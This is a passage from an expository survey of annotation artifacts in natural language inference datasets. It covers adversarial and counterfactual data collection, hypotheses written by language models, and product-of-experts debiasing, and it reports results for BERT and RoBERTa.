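The usual link between negation and contradiction mostly disappeared, but word overlap became a much stronger clue. In the pairs of similar news sentences, entailed hypotheses shared 47% of their words with the premise and contradictions shared 22%. When workers wrote the news hypotheses, the figures were 24% and 18%. The stronger overlap clue may be hard to avoid, because two independently written sentences seldom entail each other unless they are nearly identical.

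Vania and colleagues conclude that writing examples is still the best method known. Their evidence is strongest for RoBERTa's performance on other tasks, where the automatically paired data lowered the average by four to five points and the written data changed it by half a point or less. BERT showed hardly any difference. On NLI, the written and paired Wikipedia data gave almost the same average over nine test sets, 53.6% and 53.8% respectively.

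### Writing hypotheses that fool a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave workers a reason to avoid the familiar clues. To make the dataset known as ANLI, they followed these steps:

1. A worker reads a short passage and a target label, then writes a hypothesis to fit them.
2. A model labels the pair, and the worker sees its probabilities.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
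4. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third decides if there is a disagreement.

The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new pairs and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. The first round used BERT, and the second and third used groups of RoBERTa models. The test sets contain only checked pairs that the model labeled incorrectly, but the 162,865 training pairs also include some it labeled correctly.

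If workers are asked to write examples that fool a model, using "nobody" to make a contradiction will probably not fool one that has learned this clue from SNLI. Hypothesis-only versions of RoBERTa show how well this method of collecting data worked. In the table, "all data" means SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and a fact-checking dataset.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
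| All data | both sentences | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |
| All data | hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% |
| ANLI | hypothesis only | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 47.0% |

A classifier that relies on the clues from SNLI and MultiNLI does no better than guessing on ANLI. But one trained on ANLI's own hypotheses beats guessing by 8 to 18 points, so workers who avoided the old clues left new ones. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses.

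In the last two rounds, giving RoBERTa the passage raised its score by less than three points. Those test sets consist of pairs that earlier RoBERTa models got wrong, so they are bound to be difficult for another RoBERTa model, and the small gain doesn't mean that the passage is irrelevant.

Training on ANLI did little to reduce reliance on the older clues. RoBERTa scored 84.7% on SNLI's Hard subset with ANLI in its training data and 84.5% without it. Nie and colleagues write that ANLI seems particularly useful for four of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, including negation and word overlap. Their RoBERTa results support this only in part. Accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on the numbers test and by a smaller amount on the antonym test, but it changed by less than one point on negation and word overlap.

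### Editing a pair so that its label changes

Someone who edits an existing pair has less opportunity to leave a habit behind, because most of the words are already there. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked workers to change as little as possible in SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct. Some workers edited the hypothesis and others the premise:

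- The premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors". Changing the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field" makes a contradiction.
- A premise about an Indian man standing on a river bank is neutral towards "He is fishing". If the man stands there "with only a camera", the hypothesis becomes false.

Each original pair gained two edited hypotheses and two edited premises, one for each of the other labels. Three of the five resulting pairs therefore have the same hypothesis but different labels, so a model can't tell them apart without the premise. The training set has about 8,300 pairs. The table compares it with ordinary SNLI data.

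| Training data | Hypothesis-only accuracy, SNLI | BERT, SNLI | BERT, edited premises | BERT, edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 60.2% | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 44.0% | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 69.0% | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The edited data helped most on pairs where only the premise had changed. On those pairs, BERT trained on the edited data scored ten points higher than BERT trained on 60 times as much ordinary data.

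The hypothesis-only score of 44.0% is nine points above the majority baseline, although Kaushik and colleagues describe it as not appreciably better than random guessing. The gap may exist because, in two of the five pairs in each group, a worker rewrote the hypothesis to fit a particular label. These rewrites can carry new clues, just as SNLI's original hypotheses did.

The edited test pairs come from the same kind of workers following the same instructions as the edited training pairs, so testing on them can't show whether the gain carries over to other data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) checked this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They found that models trained on the edited data generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and did worse on some challenge examples.

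*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers a possible explanation. It divides an example's features into those that properly determine the label and those that are artifacts. An ideal edit changes the features that matter and leaves the artifacts alone, but workers who follow simple patterns may change only a few of the features that matter. If they often change where a scene takes place and never how many people are in it, the number of people stays the same whenever the label changes, and a model could learn to ignore numbers, although they matter for inference too.

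### Hypotheses written by language models

One possible way to avoid the clues is to have language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had followed. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each model's set.

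| Hypotheses written by | Naive Bayes, trained on the same source | BERT, trained on the same source | Naive Bayes, trained on SNLI | BERT, trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 64% | 72% | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% | 67% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

All three models' hypotheses contained stronger clues than people's did. The classifiers trained on SNLI even did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own, so many of the crowd workers' clues must also appear in GPT-4's hypotheses, and more consistently.

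The cause was repetition rather than wrong labels. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 93% of SNLI's. But "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool", which is a good contradiction but a poor test when it appears thousands of times. A person would soon notice the repetition, but a language model that answers each request separately has no record of its earlier answers.

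Some of the words that predicted a label came from the worked example in the instructions. "Sitting" and "couch" indicated contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses, and "catch" indicated neutral in Llama's. This makes it more plausible that the same example primed SNLI's workers, though language models are known to copy from their prompts.

These models date from 2023. Newer models also reproduced the clues when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave them MultiNLI's instructions in 2026, but they did so much less when told to avoid the clues.

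In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested whether training Llama 2 7B on such data makes it depend more on shortcuts. They trained one copy to write MultiNLI-style pairs and another to label them. They then trained the second copy further on up to 73,080 of the synthetic pairs, or on the same number of original ones, and tested it on HANS.

They had predicted that the synthetic data would raise accuracy on MultiNLI and lower it on HANS. This happened clearly in only one of six settings, which differed in how much MultiNLI data the model had already seen. The original data usually raised HANS accuracy more than the synthetic data did, or lowered it less, but the difference was smaller than they had expected.

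Their counts suggest the reason is that hypotheses using only words from the premise became more common in the synthetic data but hardly more reliable as a clue to entailment. They make up 3.9% of hypotheses in synthetic entailments, compared with 1.6% in MultiNLI, but they also became more common in the other two classes. A pair with such a hypothesis is an entailment 92% of the time in the synthetic data and 90% in the original. When Zhang and Pavlick selected pairs in which the clue was always right, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS fell towards zero.

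### Training a model alongside a biased one

Researchers can also keep the data and change how a model learns from it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), and He et al. (2019) independently proposed much the same method, known as a product of experts. They train a bias model that can use only the suspected clues, for example by reading only the hypothesis. They then freeze it, train the main model together with it, and test the main model alone.

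During training, the two models' probabilities for each label k are multiplied and rescaled to add up to one:

p̂(k) = p(k) × b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) × b(j),

where p is the main model's probability and b the bias model's. Training raises p̂ for the correct label by adjusting only the main model.

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is outside", and the bias model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main model is untrained and gives each label a probability of 1/3. With the standard loss, the push on the main model's score for the correct label is 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the probability the main model gives that label.

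| Training | Correct label | Combined probability of the correct label | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | any | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| With the bias model | contradiction | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| With the bias model | entailment | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the label is contradiction, the combined prediction is already nearly right, so the main model learns only about a seventh as much from the pair as it normally would. If the label is entailment, the main model learns more than usual. When the bias model assigns each label a probability of one third, training proceeds as normal.

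He and colleagues tried the method with the same three limited classifiers they had used for deletion. The table shows the results for BERT. The HANS columns give F1 scores on the non-entailed pairs for BERT trained on MultiNLI.

| Bias model | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS: overlap | HANS: subsequence | HANS: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
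| Hypothesis only | 89.8% | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Bag of words | 84.7% | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Handmade features | 86.5% | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

BERT's scores also rose on the entailed HANS pairs, so it wasn't merely switching to the opposite answer, as it had after deletion. Scores on the ordinary tests fell by 0.2 to 6.1 points.

The size of the gains is less certain. A hypothesis-only bias model can't detect word overlap, yet it produced the largest improvement on the overlap pairs. Copies of BERT trained the same way can differ by tens of points on these pairs, so some of that improvement may be luck. Clark and colleagues, who also saw large differences between runs, found a smaller effect. With a bias model based on word overlap, BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.9% on HANS and fell from 84.2% to 83.0% on MultiNLI.

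A simpler method did slightly better in Clark and colleagues' comparison. They weighted each training pair by one minus the bias model's probability for the correct label, so a pair whose correct label got 0.9 had a weight of 0.1. This reduces the influence of easy pairs without deleting them, and it raised BERT's score on HANS to 69.2% while lowering its MultiNLI score by less than a point. But weighting fails for some kinds of clue. When they added a symbol that nearly always ruled out one label, the bias model gave the correct label about 50% on almost every pair, so the weights were nearly equal and had little effect, whereas the product handled this clue well.

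### What the main model loses

A bias model that learns more than the artifacts can hurt the main model. He et al.'s bag-of-words classifier reached 81.2% on SNLI, which it could hardly have done through artifacts alone. When they trained DAM alongside it, DAM's accuracy on SNLI fell from 85.3% to 62.6%. DAM also ignores word order, so the classifier had already learned most of what DAM can. BERT, which can use word order, lost only six points.

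The product also rests on an assumption. Clark and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule:

p(label | pair) ∝ p(label | the rest of the pair) × p(label | clue) / p(label).

This holds only if the clue is independent of everything else in the pair once the label is known. To test what happens when it isn't, they added two symbols to each MultiNLI hypothesis. The first usually matched the label, and the second showed whether the first was reliable. The bias model received only the first symbol, so it relied on that symbol even when it was random. The main model learned to offset this error by lowering the probability of the label the first symbol indicated. Tested alone, it gave the label indicated by a random symbol a probability of only 22.5%, compared with one third for an unbiased model.

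To prevent this, Clark and colleagues raised b(k) to a power g, which the main model learns to set for each pair to control how much the bias model counts. This solved the problem with the two symbols, but the main model can also set g close to zero and learn the clues itself. On HANS, BERT trained this way scored 64.0%, barely above ordinary training. Adding a penalty to keep the bias model in use raised the score to 66.2%, but they chose its strength using the test set, so that figure is probably a little too high.

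A method that reduces a model's reliance on one clue may not reduce its reliance on others. On the negation stress test by Naik and colleagues, where every hypothesis ends in "and false is not true", BERT's F1 score for entailment was 2.4 after ordinary training. Training it alongside a hypothesis-only model, which can easily learn that "not" suggests contradiction, raised the score only to 7.3. The strange ending may also confuse BERT for other reasons.

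Both teams had to know roughly where the clues were before they could build a bias model. Even that isn't enough if a clue is always right. When He and colleagues put the correct label at the start of every SNLI training hypothesis, the bias model labelled every pair correctly and left the main model nothing to learn from. Ordinary training failed too, because the planted word always matched the label that real inference would produce. In that situation, a model can learn to distinguish the clue from real inference only from new examples in which the two lead to different labels.
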